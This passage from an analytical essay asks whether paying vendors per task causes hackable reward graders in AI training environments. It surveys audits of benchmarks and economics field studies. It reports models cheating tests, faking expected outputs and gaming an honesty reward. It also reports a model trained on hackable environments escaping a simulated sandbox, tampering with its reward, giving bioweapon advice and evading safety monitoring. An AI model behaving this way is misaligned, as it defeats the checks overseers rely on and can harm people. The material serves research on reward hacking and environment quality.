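| Difficulty of the work | Only after long testing | Mainly in graders for complex or open-ended tasks, even at careful firms | More time per task and better tools |

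The account by @SkyeSharkie is the hardest to explain without incentives. The firm discouraged staff from reporting faults they had already found, so more skill in finding bugs wouldn't have helped. The difficulty of fixing the faults may have contributed, but a firm that wanted good environments would at least have kept a list of them.

The crashes that Auriel W describes fit a lack of skill better than deliberate neglect of what customers can't see. A lab can find out that an environment crashes under light use by running it, so a vendor that neglected only hidden faults would fix the crashes first. The crashes could also come from firms that had never sold anything and didn't yet know what buyers test. Her support-ticket example is less clear, since a grader that checks only a ticket's status is quick to write and passes the usual checks.

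The difficulty of the work must explain part of the problem too. Anthropic found flawed environments in its own training mix, and it seems likely that its staff, who aren't paid per task, had built some of them. Incentives could still have played a part, since employees also have deadlines.

The explanations also overlap. A grader for a legal memo is hard to inspect because it is hard to write, which gives a vendor the opportunity to neglect it. Skill also depends partly on incentives, because a firm that earns nothing extra for good graders has little reason to hire people who can write them. Invisible Technologies' *Why frontier labs outsource RL environments* puts the industry's whole supply of engineers at a few hundred and says that knowledge of each field is scarce. The founder who told Barber and Denain that experts aren't hard to find evidently disagrees. The two sources may mean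 different kinds of expertise, since a good lawyer can't necessarily write a grader that a model can't cheat.

Easy money may also attract people who don't plan to stay. In *Don't build an RL environment startup*, andersonbcdefg writes that a person with free time has "basically no downside" to quickly building an environment and trying to sell it to a lab. The half-joking essay argues that the business can't last, because an environment loses its value once models have learned the skill it teaches. A seller who expects to leave within a year has little use for a good reputation, which would otherwise be the main reason to harden an environment. But the essay also predicts that labs will soon have all the simple copies they need. The remaining work would go to people who can build something harder, and they would have more reason to stay.

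Vendors' bug records could help a lab tell whether faults come mainly from incentives or from a lack of skill or the difficulty of the work. If incentives are the main cause, many of the faults that the lab discovers later should appear in the records with dates before delivery. Otherwise, most of them should be missing. But a firm that discourages bug reports would also have short records, so the lab would still need to ask the people who built the tasks what they knew.

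## How often are task rewards flawed, and does payment explain it?

To find out how common bad graders are, someone has to test the graders in a collection of tasks, because complaints from inside the trade don't establish a rate. Several groups ran such tests in 2026, mostly on public collections, because outsiders can't inspect the tasks that labs buy.

A grader can accept wrong work, which makes the task hackable, or reject correct work. Auditors find the first fault by trying to cheat the grader, and the second by reading failed attempts to see whether any deserved to pass. An audit designed to find one fault will therefore miss much of the other, so a "share of flawed tasks" can mean very different things depending on which faults the auditors looked for.

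### Command-line tasks that accept wrong work

The largest search for flawed rewards covers tasks in which a model works at a command line, for example to configure a server. Bercovich and colleagues tested 1,860 distinct tasks from five public collections. They added an instruction to each prompt to pass the tests without solving the task as intended. They then ran leading models of early 2026 more than 40,000 times, and another model judged which of the passing attempts were cheats. This flagged 395 tasks. After more runs and some checks by hand, 331 remained, or 17.8% of the tasks tested.

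Two later papers by overlapping teams give different totals of hackable tasks for the same collections. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reported 323 in June, and *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* reported 409 in October.

| Hackable tasks | April (Bercovich and colleagues) | June (Zhong and colleagues) | October (*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*) |
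|---|---|---|---|
| SETA collection (1,376 tasks) | 241 | 238 | 238 |
| Other four collections (484 different tasks) | 90 | 85 | 171 |
| All (1,860 different tasks) | 331 (17.8%) | 323 (17.4%) | 409 (22.0%) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 alone (89 tasks) | 14 | 13 | 47 |

Zhong and colleagues put their own rate at 16%, but they divided a count that excludes duplicates by a total that includes them. With the right total, the April and June rates are almost the same. The October count is higher, although all three papers report the same 3,632 cheating runs. The number for SETA didn't change between June and October, so the whole increase comes from the other four collections, where the count doubled. The new total is higher than the 395 candidates from the first search, so it must rest on additional evidence or a looser rule, but it is unclear which. The range of 17 to 18% has the clearer basis, and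 the three papers shouldn't count as three independent audits.

The judging seems to have been fairly reliable. Zhong and colleagues manually checked the first 49 tasks with a confirmed cheat and found no mistakes, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%. Most of the cheats were crude. In 2,243 of the 3,632 runs, the solution passed the tests without any real logic, and in 1,071 the model made up the expected output (some runs did both). Someone who spent an hour trying to fool these graders would probably have found many of the same gaps.

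The rate describes what a grader lets through when a model is told to cheat. A model in training isn't told to cheat, and may take a long time to find a loophole or never find one. Even when told to cheat, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task honestly in 1,027 runs, nearly as often as it cheated.

However, stronger models find more loopholes. The October paper tested newer models on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks that a weaker model could solve honestly, with three attempts per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated on 37% of them and Claude Opus 5 on 87%. When the models could also read the grader's code, each of the three models tested cheated on at least 95% of the tasks. Whether a task is hackable therefore depends on which model is attempting it. A vendor could deliver a grader that withstands every model available in January but fails against the one the lab is training in December.

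### Coding tasks that accept wrong work

The most careful audit of coding tasks is also one of the smallest. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a public set of 500 repair tasks from open-source software. All 49 come from two of the twelve projects in the set.

An attacking model received the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the real fix, with instructions not to copy the fix. It proposed up to three patches per task that were meant to pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan ran the patches the model was confident in, then compared each one that passed with the real fix on 6 to 12 inputs. The task counted as hackable if any result differed.

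This comparison changed the findings. The first version of the paper, from June, reported 14 hackable tasks, or 28.6%. On three of them, it turned out, the only passing "cheat" was the correct fix. The November revision therefore gives 11 tasks, or 22.4%. With so few tasks, the true rate for similar ones could be anywhere from about 13 to 36%. The result also depends on the attacker:

| Attacking model | Passing patch differs from the real fix on some input | Differs on a case the bug report describes |
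|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (average of three rounds) | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without seeing the real fix (average of three rounds) | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The middle column probably overstates the problem, since two good fixes can differ on a case the task doesn't mention. The last column is stricter. The last row comes closest to training, where a model doesn't see the real fix, although the attacker in that row still saw the tests.

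Hackable tasks also look easier. Across 134 public submissions to the benchmark, the average pass rate was 63.5% on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack and 25.7% on the rest. This fits the earlier point that a minimum pass rate favors tasks with loopholes. Rajan attributes most of the gap to the fact that a task nobody can pass can't be hacked either. Weak tests also widen the gap modestly.

Rajan also checked attempts that had already served as training data for open models. The tests had approved every one of them.

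- In the data behind the coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B, 60 of 873 attempts (6.9%) were wrong fixes. Other model reviews put the share between 6.4 and 10.5%.
- In R2E-Gym, a public training set, 26 of 485 were wrong (5.4%).
- In Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces, 9 of 384 were wrong (2.3%).

In these sets, roughly 2 to 7% of the rewarded attempts that Rajan checked didn't deserve their reward, far less than the share of tasks that a determined attacker can hack. But these attempts were collected once and filtered by the tests. In reinforcement learning, a shortcut that starts at 2% of successes can become more common. Models made all the final judgments, and no person checked them.

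The effect of the definition is clearest on DeepSWE, a newer coding benchmark. Rajan confirmed that 12 of 1,344 passing patches (0.9%) were wrong. Another audit, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of passing attempts there, though the two audits looked at different models and attempts. TestJack writes new tests for requirements that a patch may violate and rejects the patch if it fails any of them. Rajan counted a patch as wrong only if it gave a different result on a stated requirement and three model reviews then agreed that it was wrong. Rajan calls the 0.9% a lower bound, and the true rate for this benchmark presumably lies between the two figures.

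### Coding tasks that reject right work

In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI looked mainly for the opposite fault. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 runs. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation, such as a function name the prompt never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the prompt didn't describe, and 5.1% had other problems.

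This rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because tasks that reject correct work are bound to be common among those a good model keeps failing. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the full set, which is a minimum because the other 362 tasks may also include faulty ones. The faults had also survived an earlier review, in which OpenAI had three experts check each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 to create SWE-bench Verified in 2024.

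The company then recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and audited that too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of 731 tasks for review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). Most of the broken tasks had tests that were too strict, or prompts that left out or contradicted what the tests required. Tests that checked too little to catch incomplete work were the main fault in only 4.1% of the benchmark according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers.

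The figure for tests that accept wrong work may be low because of how the filter worked. It relied on models' attempts and the records of their failures, so it was more likely to catch good work that failed than a loophole that no model had used yet. Rajan later attacked 100 tasks from the benchmark's second version and found that 23 accepted a wrong patch. By then, according to Rajan, the maintainers had spent 404 engineer-hours and repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks. That is about 33 minutes per task across the whole set, which evidently isn't enough to remove most loopholes.

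Making a grader harder to cheat can also make it reject correct work. When Zhong and colleagues had models tighten the graders of 77 terminal tasks, successful cheating fell, but the pass rate for honest attempts also fell, from 76% to 65%. If a lab judged a vendor only on how many of its tasks were hackable, the vendor could improve its record by making its tests too strict.

### Anthropic's review of its own environments

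Public tasks are only a stand-in for what labs train on. Anthropic has given a fuller account of its own training environments, but it includes few numbers.

Anthropic noticed only late in training that Claude Sonnet 3.7, a 2025 model, tended to cheat, and it has been building tools to catch reward hacking since then. These grew from a handful of automatic classifiers into a review of every environment before and during training. They didn't prevent a setback with Mythos Preview in February 2026. The model had begun to leave notes for "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it exploited a reward for honesty by adding many caveats. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments involved.

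By spring, vetting had fallen behind production. Staff had to decide on every environment the tools flagged, and faults came in faster than they could filter or fix them. The company also discovered that setup mistakes had caused some runs to train on the model's private reasoning. It tries hard to avoid this because such training could teach a model to hide its thinking.

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month, during which it flagged more than 10% of them. This freeze was separate from the summer pause of riskier environments. Anthropic wrote a specification that all rewards and environments now have to meet, and it rebuilt its review process. The people responsible for the environments tested and repaired them during the freeze, and every repaired environment had to be recertified before returning to training.

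In the new process, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The tools missed other flaws. Anthropic is tightening the rules for dismissing a flag. In September, it said that it had renewed its efforts to repair or remove environments that encourage bad behavior, and that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

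This 10% isn't comparable with the 17 to 18% of the terminal tasks, so it doesn't show that labs' environments are better. Anthropic's figure counts environments, each of which may hold many tasks, and it includes reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty configuration. It also covers only what monitoring and review caught in a mix that the company had already filtered, while the terminal figure comes from a deliberate attack on every task. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the flagged environments it had bought, but it asked owners to fix the environments "they'd built", which suggests that many came from its own staff.

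A reviewer with a long queue can clear a flag quickly by calling it a false alarm, and nobody may notice for months. Anthropic doesn't say why its reviewers wrongly dismissed these flags, and they may simply have been hard cases. But if the queue played a part, this is the same problem that vendors have with graders, even though the reviewers aren't paid by the task.

### What hackable environments do to a model

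Anthropic trained a large, Opus-sized model on 80 real environments to find out what such flaws can do. Each environment had either been hacked in at least one actual training run or been found hackable during review.

The company then tested the model in simulations, some based on recent incidents in which AI models had broken into real systems. Another model made up the output of every command, so no real systems were at risk. The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated systems belonging to its developer and to other companies. In other tests it was willing to tamper with its own reward function and to give advice on building biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. It also repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat.

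The model didn't behave as badly in the cybersecurity simulations before this training, and neither did several models that Anthropic has released, so the training is the likely cause. Where no grader was apparent and misbehaving couldn't earn a high reward, the model seemed well behaved, and there was no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or sabotage research. It had apparently learned to pursue high scores by almost any means, which is narrower than a general tendency to do harm but much harder to notice in ordinary tests.

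A training mix of only hackable environments is an extreme case, and the experiment didn't measure how much damage a mix with 5 or 10% of them would do. The released models, which were trained on a filtered but imperfect mix, did much better in the same simulations. Anthropic suspects that the remaining flaws contributed to its own models' break-ins but doesn't consider them the only cause.

Tasks that reject correct work can also contribute to misaligned behavior. Anthropic lists environments that are impossible to solve without cheating among the defects most responsible for it.

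The effect on a model's skills is less certain. Rajan mentions a preregistered experiment on short Python exercises in which leaky tests changed the score on new problems by just 0.20 points. Rajan also mentions another project that reported gains from training with stronger tests. If the damage shows up more in behavior than in skill, a lab that compares vendors by how much their tasks raise a benchmark score may see little wrong with one whose graders are easy to cheat.

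### The argument from base rates

These findings don't show whether payment causes the flaws. If an audit found that 18% of a vendor's tasks were hackable, that alone wouldn't show that the piece rate was to blame, because hackable tasks are about as common in public collections, where volunteers or software made many of the tasks.

Terminal-Bench is a community project whose contributors can earn authorship of a paper. Terminal-Bench (2025) thanked 100 contributors on GitHub when announcing its second version. By the April count, about 16% of the tasks in each of its two versions were hackable. The rate was 17.5% for SETA, whose tasks are generated by software, and Terminal-Bench-Pro had the highest rate, at 24.0%. The lowest rate, 12.9%, was for a collection from OpenThoughts-Agent, a project that the vendors Snorkel AI and Bespoke Labs helped launch. That figure is 9 tasks out of 70, so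 the true rate could easily be anywhere from 7 to 23%, which is too uncertain to justify crediting the vendors.

So graders can be bad even without a piece rate. Payment can explain at most the difference between how often a vendor's tasks are flawed and how often comparable tasks made without a piece rate are. If 30% of the vendor's tasks were hackable and 18% of the comparable ones were, payment could explain at most 12 of the 30 percentage points, or two fifths of the vendor's hackable tasks. Neither actual rate is available, since none of the audits of public collections sampled tasks that a vendor had sold to a lab.

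OpenAI attributes the flaws in the SWE-bench family to the material the tasks were built from. The bug reports and tests come from open-source projects, whose developers wrote them for each other, often during long discussions. The tests were meant to check one particular change, not to judge every possible solution. Tasks built from this material would have the same flaws even if the engineer who built them earned a fixed salary.

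But base rates are weaker evidence against multitask theory than they seem, because the theory covers any reward for visible work, including a place on a paper's author list. A volunteer gets credit when the project accepts a task, and usually none for spending another five hours trying to break its grader. If neither volunteers nor vendors gain from making graders harder to exploit, the theory would predict high rates of hackable tasks in both groups. The same could be true of a lab's salaried staff.

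A more useful comparison would be with tasks whose makers had a reason to harden them. Rajan's attacks on newer benchmarks allow a rough version of this, since they used the same attacking model and the same rule for counting a hack. The model found hacks in 23% of the tasks it attacked in SWE-bench Pro V2, 8.0% in DeepSWE, 3.2% in Terminal-Bench 4.1 and 1.5% in Terminal-Bench-Science. According to the October paper, Terminal-Bench's maintainers had by then added an automatic search for exploits to their auditing. That may be why hacks were rarer in their newer tasks, though the kinds of task also differ, and an answer to a scientific problem may be harder to fake than a software patch. Either way, a high rate of hackable tasks isn't inevitable. Attacking the graders before release probably lowers the rate a good deal, and payment could influence whether anyone does it.

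### A comparison that would isolate payment

A lab could settle the question with an experiment. It would order one kind of task from several vendors and randomly assign each project to be paid per accepted task or by the hour, with about the same expected total pay. The instructions, tools and acceptance check would be identical. Without random assignment, labs might choose hourly contracts for the hardest work, which would make hourly pay look worse than it is.

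After delivery, auditors who didn't know which contract applied would use the same model to attack every grader several times, and would confirm each cheat by running it against the reference solution. They would also count the tasks whose graders reject correct work. If the theory is right, piece-rate projects should deliver more tasks per hour and pass the acceptance check just as often, but more of their tasks should be hackable. The extra flaws should mostly be ones the check can't detect. If lack of skill or the difficulty of the work causes the flaws instead, the two groups should have similar results.

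The experiment would be affordable. If the tasks were independent, the lab would need about 200 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 18% and 30%. But tasks by the same engineer are likely to be correlated, because an engineer who overlooks something in one grader tends to overlook it in the next. With ten tasks per engineer and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, the lab would need about 375 tasks per group. At $200 to $2,000 per task, the 750 tasks would cost between $150,000 and $1.5 million, roughly the size of one quarterly contract. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 18% versus 23%, would cost more because it takes about 1,000 tasks per group even before correcting for this correlation.

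Labs could also study the effect of payment using records they already have. Anthropic, for example, could sort the environments it flagged in April by who made them and on what terms. A lab could then look for a vendor that moved from a piece rate to hourly pay, and compare the change in how often its environments were flawed with the change at a vendor whose contract stayed the same. This would be more informative than simply comparing bought and in-house environments. That comparison would be hard to interpret, because the lab may buy the kinds it finds hardest to build, and reviewers may look more critically at an outsider's work.

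None of the audits discussed here makes such a comparison or records how the people who made the tasks were paid. The audits provide strong evidence that hackable tasks are common, but they can't show how much payment contributes to the problem, if at all.

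## Does the theory hold where it has been tested in other work?

Economists have tested the theory in factories and schools by offering people extra pay for the part of a job that managers measure, then checking, sometimes in secret, what happened to the rest. The results are mixed and seem to depend a lot on whether anyone could see the work that earned no extra pay.

### Factory workers and secret inspectors

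The closest test took place in five clock and electronics factories in the Chinese province of Fujian. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) observed 126 workers doing simple jobs such as packing wall clocks or fitting parts into clock mechanisms. Managers counted each worker's output, but they checked at most 5% of the products for defects and kept no record of who had made them, so a careless worker was unlikely to be caught. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every unit and noted who had made it.

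Each worker spent about a day with a bonus and a day without one, in random order. The bonus paid for every unit above an hourly target, which workers had reached in only 12% of hours before the experiment. In one session it added about 40% to the average worker's daily pay. On the day without a bonus, workers got a letter thanking them for their hard work, because the bonus also came with a letter and the attention alone might have changed how they worked. (It did: the thank-you letter raised output by about 9%.)

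Some of the factories normally paid by the hour and others by the piece, and the two groups reacted very differently:

| Usual pay | Units per hour, no bonus | Units per hour, bonus | Defect rate, no bonus | Defect rate, bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage (64 workers) | 89.4 | 117.1 | 2.37% | 3.16% |
| Piece rate (62 workers) | 575.5 | 594.7 | 0.123% | 0.125% |

Among workers on an hourly wage, a bonus raised output by 31% and the defect rate (mistakes as a share of those a worker could have made) by a third, as multitask theory predicts. Among workers already on a piece rate, the bonus had little effect on either.

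The paper's headline figure, a 72% increase in defects across all workers, is larger than the increase in the raw averages. It comes from a regression on the logarithm of the defect rate. About a quarter of the hourly records contain no defects, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added a tiny number to every record. They report that the result doesn't depend on the size of that number, but the raw averages are easier to interpret.

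Hong and colleagues suspect that the piece-rate workers were already working about as fast as they could. If so, any damage the piece rate did to quality would have happened long before the experiment. The data can't confirm this, because the two groups did different jobs in different factories, and the piece-rate workers made far fewer mistakes to begin with. Most environment vendors already sell by the task, so a lab could raise the price it pays per task, find that the graders got no worse, and still not know whether they would have been better under an hourly contract.

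The bonus may also have been worth paying, since output rose by more than defects did. A factory whose customers return faulty clocks might accept more defects in exchange for more output, but a maker of aircraft parts would not.

Two related experiments suggest that workers cut quality mainly where nobody can trace the lapse to them. Hossain and List had earlier offered bonuses in one of the same factories, for work whose quality managers could observe, and found no loss of quality. Chetty, Saez and Sandor tested skilled workers, paying referees of the *Journal of Public Economics* to deliver their reports on time. As Hong and colleagues summarize it, the referees became significantly faster. Their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before, but their anonymous reports to the papers' authors became slightly shorter.

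### Prizes for exam results in Kenya

Teachers in western Kenya responded differently from the factory workers on an hourly wage, who let the unpaid part of their work get worse. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) studied 100 primary schools, 50 of which a charity had randomly chosen for a two-year prize program. Teachers won goods such as a suit or a tea set, worth 21 to 43% of a month's salary, if their school did well or improved a lot on the district exams. To stop schools from keeping weak pupils away, the formula gave any pupil who missed an exam a low score. In most subjects the score was 15 out of 100, below the roughly 25 a pupil would get by guessing every answer.

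By the second year, the prize schools were ahead by 0.22 standard deviations on the formula that determined the prizes. (In a normal distribution, that would move a pupil from the 50th to about the 59th percentile.) Roughly two thirds of this gain came from getting more pupils to sit the exams. The rest came from higher marks, at least partly because the pupils had learned exam technique. Headmasters reported more exam preparation sessions, and the pupils improved more on multiple-choice questions, where guessing helps, than on questions that required a written answer.

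The charity also gave pupils a separate exam that did not affect the prizes. In the second year, this exam consisted mostly of written answers, and the program's estimated effect on scores was close to zero, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate gain. Teachers still missed about a fifth of school days, set no more homework and lost as many pupils as before. A year after the program ended, the prize schools no longer scored higher on the formula.

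But none of the unpaid results got worse either. Glewwe and colleagues point out that they should have if the teachers had taken time away from ordinary teaching. The Kenyan results therefore give little support to the part of the theory in which two activities compete for the same hours. They fit Baker's model better, because the teachers worked on whatever improved the measure, and persuading a pupil to turn up and guess takes very little time. A vendor that adds a hint to a task to bring the pass rate into range is doing something similar, and it may still do as much to harden its graders as before.

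The Kenyan teachers' reports were misleading. Three quarters of those interviewed in the prize schools said the program had led them to set more homework, but their pupils reported no more homework than pupils in the other schools. Vendors' statements about how much care they take deserve the same caution.

Another school program, in Kentucky, shows a similar gap. Glewwe and colleagues cite Daniel Koretz's estimate that the program raised scores by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations on the test that determined teachers' rewards, and by much less on a test that did not.

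### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

Some teachers in Chicago raised their pupils' test scores by changing the answers. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for this cheating in the city's records from the 1990s, which contained every pupil's answer to every question. They searched for classrooms that had both a large jump in scores followed by an unusually poor result the next year and an odd pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving the same answers to a run of hard questions. These two signs are almost unrelated in honest classrooms, so finding more classrooms with both than chance would explain is evidence of cheating.

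By this method, serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5% of elementary classrooms each year. The true share was probably higher, because the method caught less than 60% of simulated cases in which a teacher corrected six answers for half the class.

In 2002, the school system let Jacob and Levitt retest over 100 classrooms a few weeks after the normal exam, under conditions that made cheating impossible. The most suspicious classes had gained 28.8 points in reading since the previous year, compared with a city average of 14.3. On the retest, their gain fell to 12.6. Classes with large gains but no suspicious answers had gained 20.6 points on the first test and 21.1 on the retest. The independent retest separated good teaching from cheating, which the original scores couldn't do.

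The teachers didn't earn a bonus for high scores, but in 1996 the city began to put schools on probation if too few pupils reached the national norm in reading. It later made some pupils repeat a year if they failed. Cheating then increased in the low-achieving classrooms most at risk. For a class well below average, the two policies added about 0.4 and 0.65 percentage points to the chance of cheating on a given test, from a base of 1.1%. Average and better classes showed no increase. The city could close a failing school and dismiss its staff, but it didn't do this to any elementary school during the period studied, so the threat alone was apparently enough to increase cheating.

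This fits Holmström's warning that the wish to impress can skew effort as much as a bonus can. Even without a piece rate, if a lab judges a vendor by acceptance rates and delivery dates, a vendor close to losing its contract has an especially strong reason to pass the acceptance check by any means.

Teachers who gave the exam to their own pupils were also about 50% more likely to cheat than those who swapped classes. A vendor would have a similar opportunity if it measured its own tasks' pass rates and reported them to a lab that didn't repeat the measurement.

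Outright fraud was still rare in Chicago, and nothing suggests that it is common among vendors. A milder practice seems to have been much more widespread in the city's schools. In many classrooms, nearly every answer sheet ended in a long row of the same letter, as if someone had filled in the blanks after the exam or told the pupils to fill them in before time ran out. Jacob and Levitt left this out of their count, partly because a teacher could defend it as ordinary exam technique. A vendor could defend many of its shortcuts in the same way. For instance, it could describe adding hints until a task reaches the required pass rate as normal tuning.

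### Road builders and deadlines

Highway repair in California resembles the environment trade more closely in one respect, because firms do skilled work for a large customer that will need them again. For some contracts, each firm bids a price and a number of working days. The state's transport department converts the days into dollars at a fixed rate and chooses the firm with the lowest total. That firm then pays a penalty for each day it is late.

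Bajari and Lewis (2009), in *Procurement Contracting with Time Incentives*, compared road contracts awarded on both price and completion time with similar ones awarded on price alone. The winners promised to finish in about 60% of the time the state's engineers had estimated, and almost always did. Their bids were about $1.5 million higher per contract, while drivers gained time worth about $6.4 million. A later version of the paper also finds that the work finished 30 to 40% faster and that the gain to drivers exceeded the extra cost.

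These gains would be less impressive if the faster repairs wore out sooner, but Bajari and Lewis assume in their economic model that they don't. A state engineer randomly checks materials during construction and monitors whether the work follows the plans. Bidders also have to post a bond worth 10% of their bid, which they forfeit if they win the contract and don't complete it. Bajari and Lewis worked mainly from contract terms, bids, payment records and traffic counts, which don't measure how long a road surface lasts. Their study is therefore good evidence that strong time incentives can be worthwhile where a customer inspects the work in progress, but weak evidence about deadlines for work whose faults stay hidden.

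The contractors did exploit a flaw in the bidding formula. In some early contracts, the penalty for each late day was smaller than the value the formula gave to each promised day. Suppose a promised day counted for $10,000 and a late day cost $6,000. By promising one day fewer than it needed, a firm could raise its price by $10,000 without losing its place in the ranking, pay the $6,000 penalty, and keep the remaining $4,000. Firms gained from every day they cut, so they promised to finish in a single day.

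The state later raised the penalty to match the formula. A one-day bid for months of road work is obvious, so the flaw cannot have stayed hidden for long. An environment vendor that finds a gap in a lab's acceptance check leaves no such sign, and the lab may keep paying for the results.

### Where the unpaid work didn't suffer

Several studies contradict the simple prediction. *Carrots that Look Like Sticks* (Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues, 2012) reports experiments in which a piece rate could produce more and better work than a fixed wage. The paper's explanation is that workers don't know how well an employer can check quality, so they infer it from how the employer pays. An employer that couldn't recognize bad work would be foolish to pay by the piece, so workers on a piece rate suspect that someone is checking and take more care.

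This could apply to a vendor's first order from a lab. The vendor doesn't yet know which graders the lab will attack, and the lab's strong machine learning researchers presumably look capable of finding the weak ones. But the effect depends on the vendor's uncertainty, which shrinks after a few deliveries as the vendor learns which tasks came back and why. If the lab returned tasks with broken containers but never one with a loose grader, the vendor would learn that nobody checks the graders, and the original prediction would apply again. The workers in Fujian were in that position, since they had presumably learned on the job how few products anyone inspected.

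*For love or money?*, a field experiment by the same team (Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and Gneezy), secretly measured every part of the work and found behavior closer to the standard theory. The experiment also gave some workers a gift that didn't depend on performance, and they responded with more of the effort their employer could see and less of the effort it couldn't. A lab that pays graders a generous fixed fee may therefore not get more careful grading. But Hong and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and Slonim in which people doing data entry responded to a high fixed wage by improving the quality of the data without entering more of it.

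The strongest contrary evidence comes from rural government schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reports an experiment that randomly assigned some schools to a program that paid teachers for improvements in their pupils' test scores. After two years, pupils in those schools were ahead of pupils in the comparison schools by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language, and the study found no harmful side effects. They did better on questions that tested understanding as well as on routine ones, and they also did better in subjects for which teachers earned no bonus.

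The effect persisted while teachers were still being paid bonuses. *Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan, 2011) reports that pupils whose teachers could earn individual bonuses throughout all five years of primary school were ahead by 0.54 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.35 in language. This result doesn't show how much of the lead would remain after the bonuses stopped, which is when the Kenyan schools lost theirs.

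The results in India and Kenya may have differed because the Kenyan prizes depended on a whole school's average, while some of the Indian bonuses depended on each teacher's own pupils. In India, the gain after two years was 0.27 standard deviations with individual bonuses and 0.16 with group bonuses, according to a summary by the research network J-PAL. Glewwe and colleagues suggest that a weak incentive may produce only low-effort tricks, while a strong one makes it worthwhile to teach better. They add that some of the Indian gains may reflect exam technique, since some of the unfamiliar questions were multiple choice.

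A second reason may be that the paid work in India directly improved the results that weren't paid for. A child who reads better can also follow a science lesson better. The teachers didn't have to choose between paid and unpaid results, and they seem to have had energy to spare. J-PAL reports that they were absent as often as before but taught more effectively when they were present.

A vendor's paid work helps its unpaid work less. An engineer who has written a hundred tasks probably writes a better grader for the next one, and a well-built simulator makes it easier to check what a model did, but the vendor still has to spend hours on hardening.

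Hong and colleagues also reviewed the wider literature and found mixed results with mostly small effects. But in many of the studies, somebody monitored the part of the work that wasn't paid for, or made workers pay for poor quality. For example, in a well-known study of a firm that installed car windshields, workers on a piece rate had to redo faulty installations at their own cost. Such studies show that piece rates can work when there is a check on quality, but they provide little evidence about what happens without one.

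### How far the results apply to vendors

No field study combines all the features of the environment trade. The nearest match for each feature differs from a vendor's situation in some important way:

| Feature of the trade | Nearest match | Important difference |
|---|---|---|
| Faults hidden at delivery | Factory workers (Hong and colleagues) | The factory couldn't trace a fault to a worker, while a lab can record which vendor supplied each task |
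| Skilled staff who know the real goal | Teachers in Kenya (Glewwe and colleagues) | Teachers there are hard to dismiss, while a vendor can lose its main customer |
| Few large buyers | Road builders (Bajari and Lewis) | The state inspects during construction, while a lab may see only the finished task |
| Repeat orders | Road builders again | Bad road work can show up during an inspection, while a loophole may appear only when a stronger model finds it |

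Some of these differences suggest that the distortion should be smaller for vendors than in the Chinese factories. A worker whose name nobody records loses nothing when a clock is faulty, whereas a vendor can lose business if the lab eventually finds the loophole, traces it to the vendor and takes it into account when placing the next order. But a lab that mixes tasks from 20 vendors in one training run may be unable to trace the loophole to the vendor responsible. And within a vendor, a contractor who has moved on to another project may be nearly as anonymous as the factory worker.

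Other differences suggest a larger effect for vendors. The factory bonus lasted a day, which left little time to discover shortcuts. In Kenya, the effect on scores under the prize formula grew from 0.13 standard deviations in the first year to 0.22 in the second, as teachers learned how the formula worked. A vendor has several quarters to learn how a lab's acceptance check works, and its engineers are good at testing software. It can also save much more time by neglecting the hidden part of the work. Looking twice at a clock takes seconds, whereas hardening took a third of the vendor's hours in the earlier example.

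The hourly workers in Fujian and the teachers in India could also respond to a bonus by working harder. Engineers at a startup who already work long hours have less room to do that, so more of any increase in output would have to come from effort taken away from the parts of the job that earn nothing.

The sizes of the effects are harder to carry over than their direction. Across all the factory workers, each 1% increase in output went with a 1.87% increase in the defect rate. In the earlier example, a vendor that skipped hardening made 50% more tasks, and the hackable share of its accepted tasks rose from 3% to 30%. At the factory's ratio, the same increase in output would raise that share to only about 6%. The vendor would then deliver about 84 sound tasks and 6 hackable ones, compared with 58 and 2 with hardening. The two firms together would be better off without hardening unless a hackable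 task did more than six times as much harm as a sound task did good.

The factory ratio is probably too low for graders. A hurried worker still handles every clock and notices some of the faults, but a vendor that skips hardening omits the step that would have revealed the loopholes. The 30% in the example was an assumption, though, and none of the field studies can replace it with a measured number. A lab could get one by randomly choosing half of an unhardened batch, paying engineers to spend five hours hardening each task in that half, and having the same model attack both halves.

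## Can the buyer measure reward integrity well enough to pay for it?

In many field studies where piece rates did little harm, someone was checking the part of the work that earned no extra pay. A lab that could check its vendors' graders could pay for reward integrity directly, and then safely pay more for volume too.

### How a measure changes the contract

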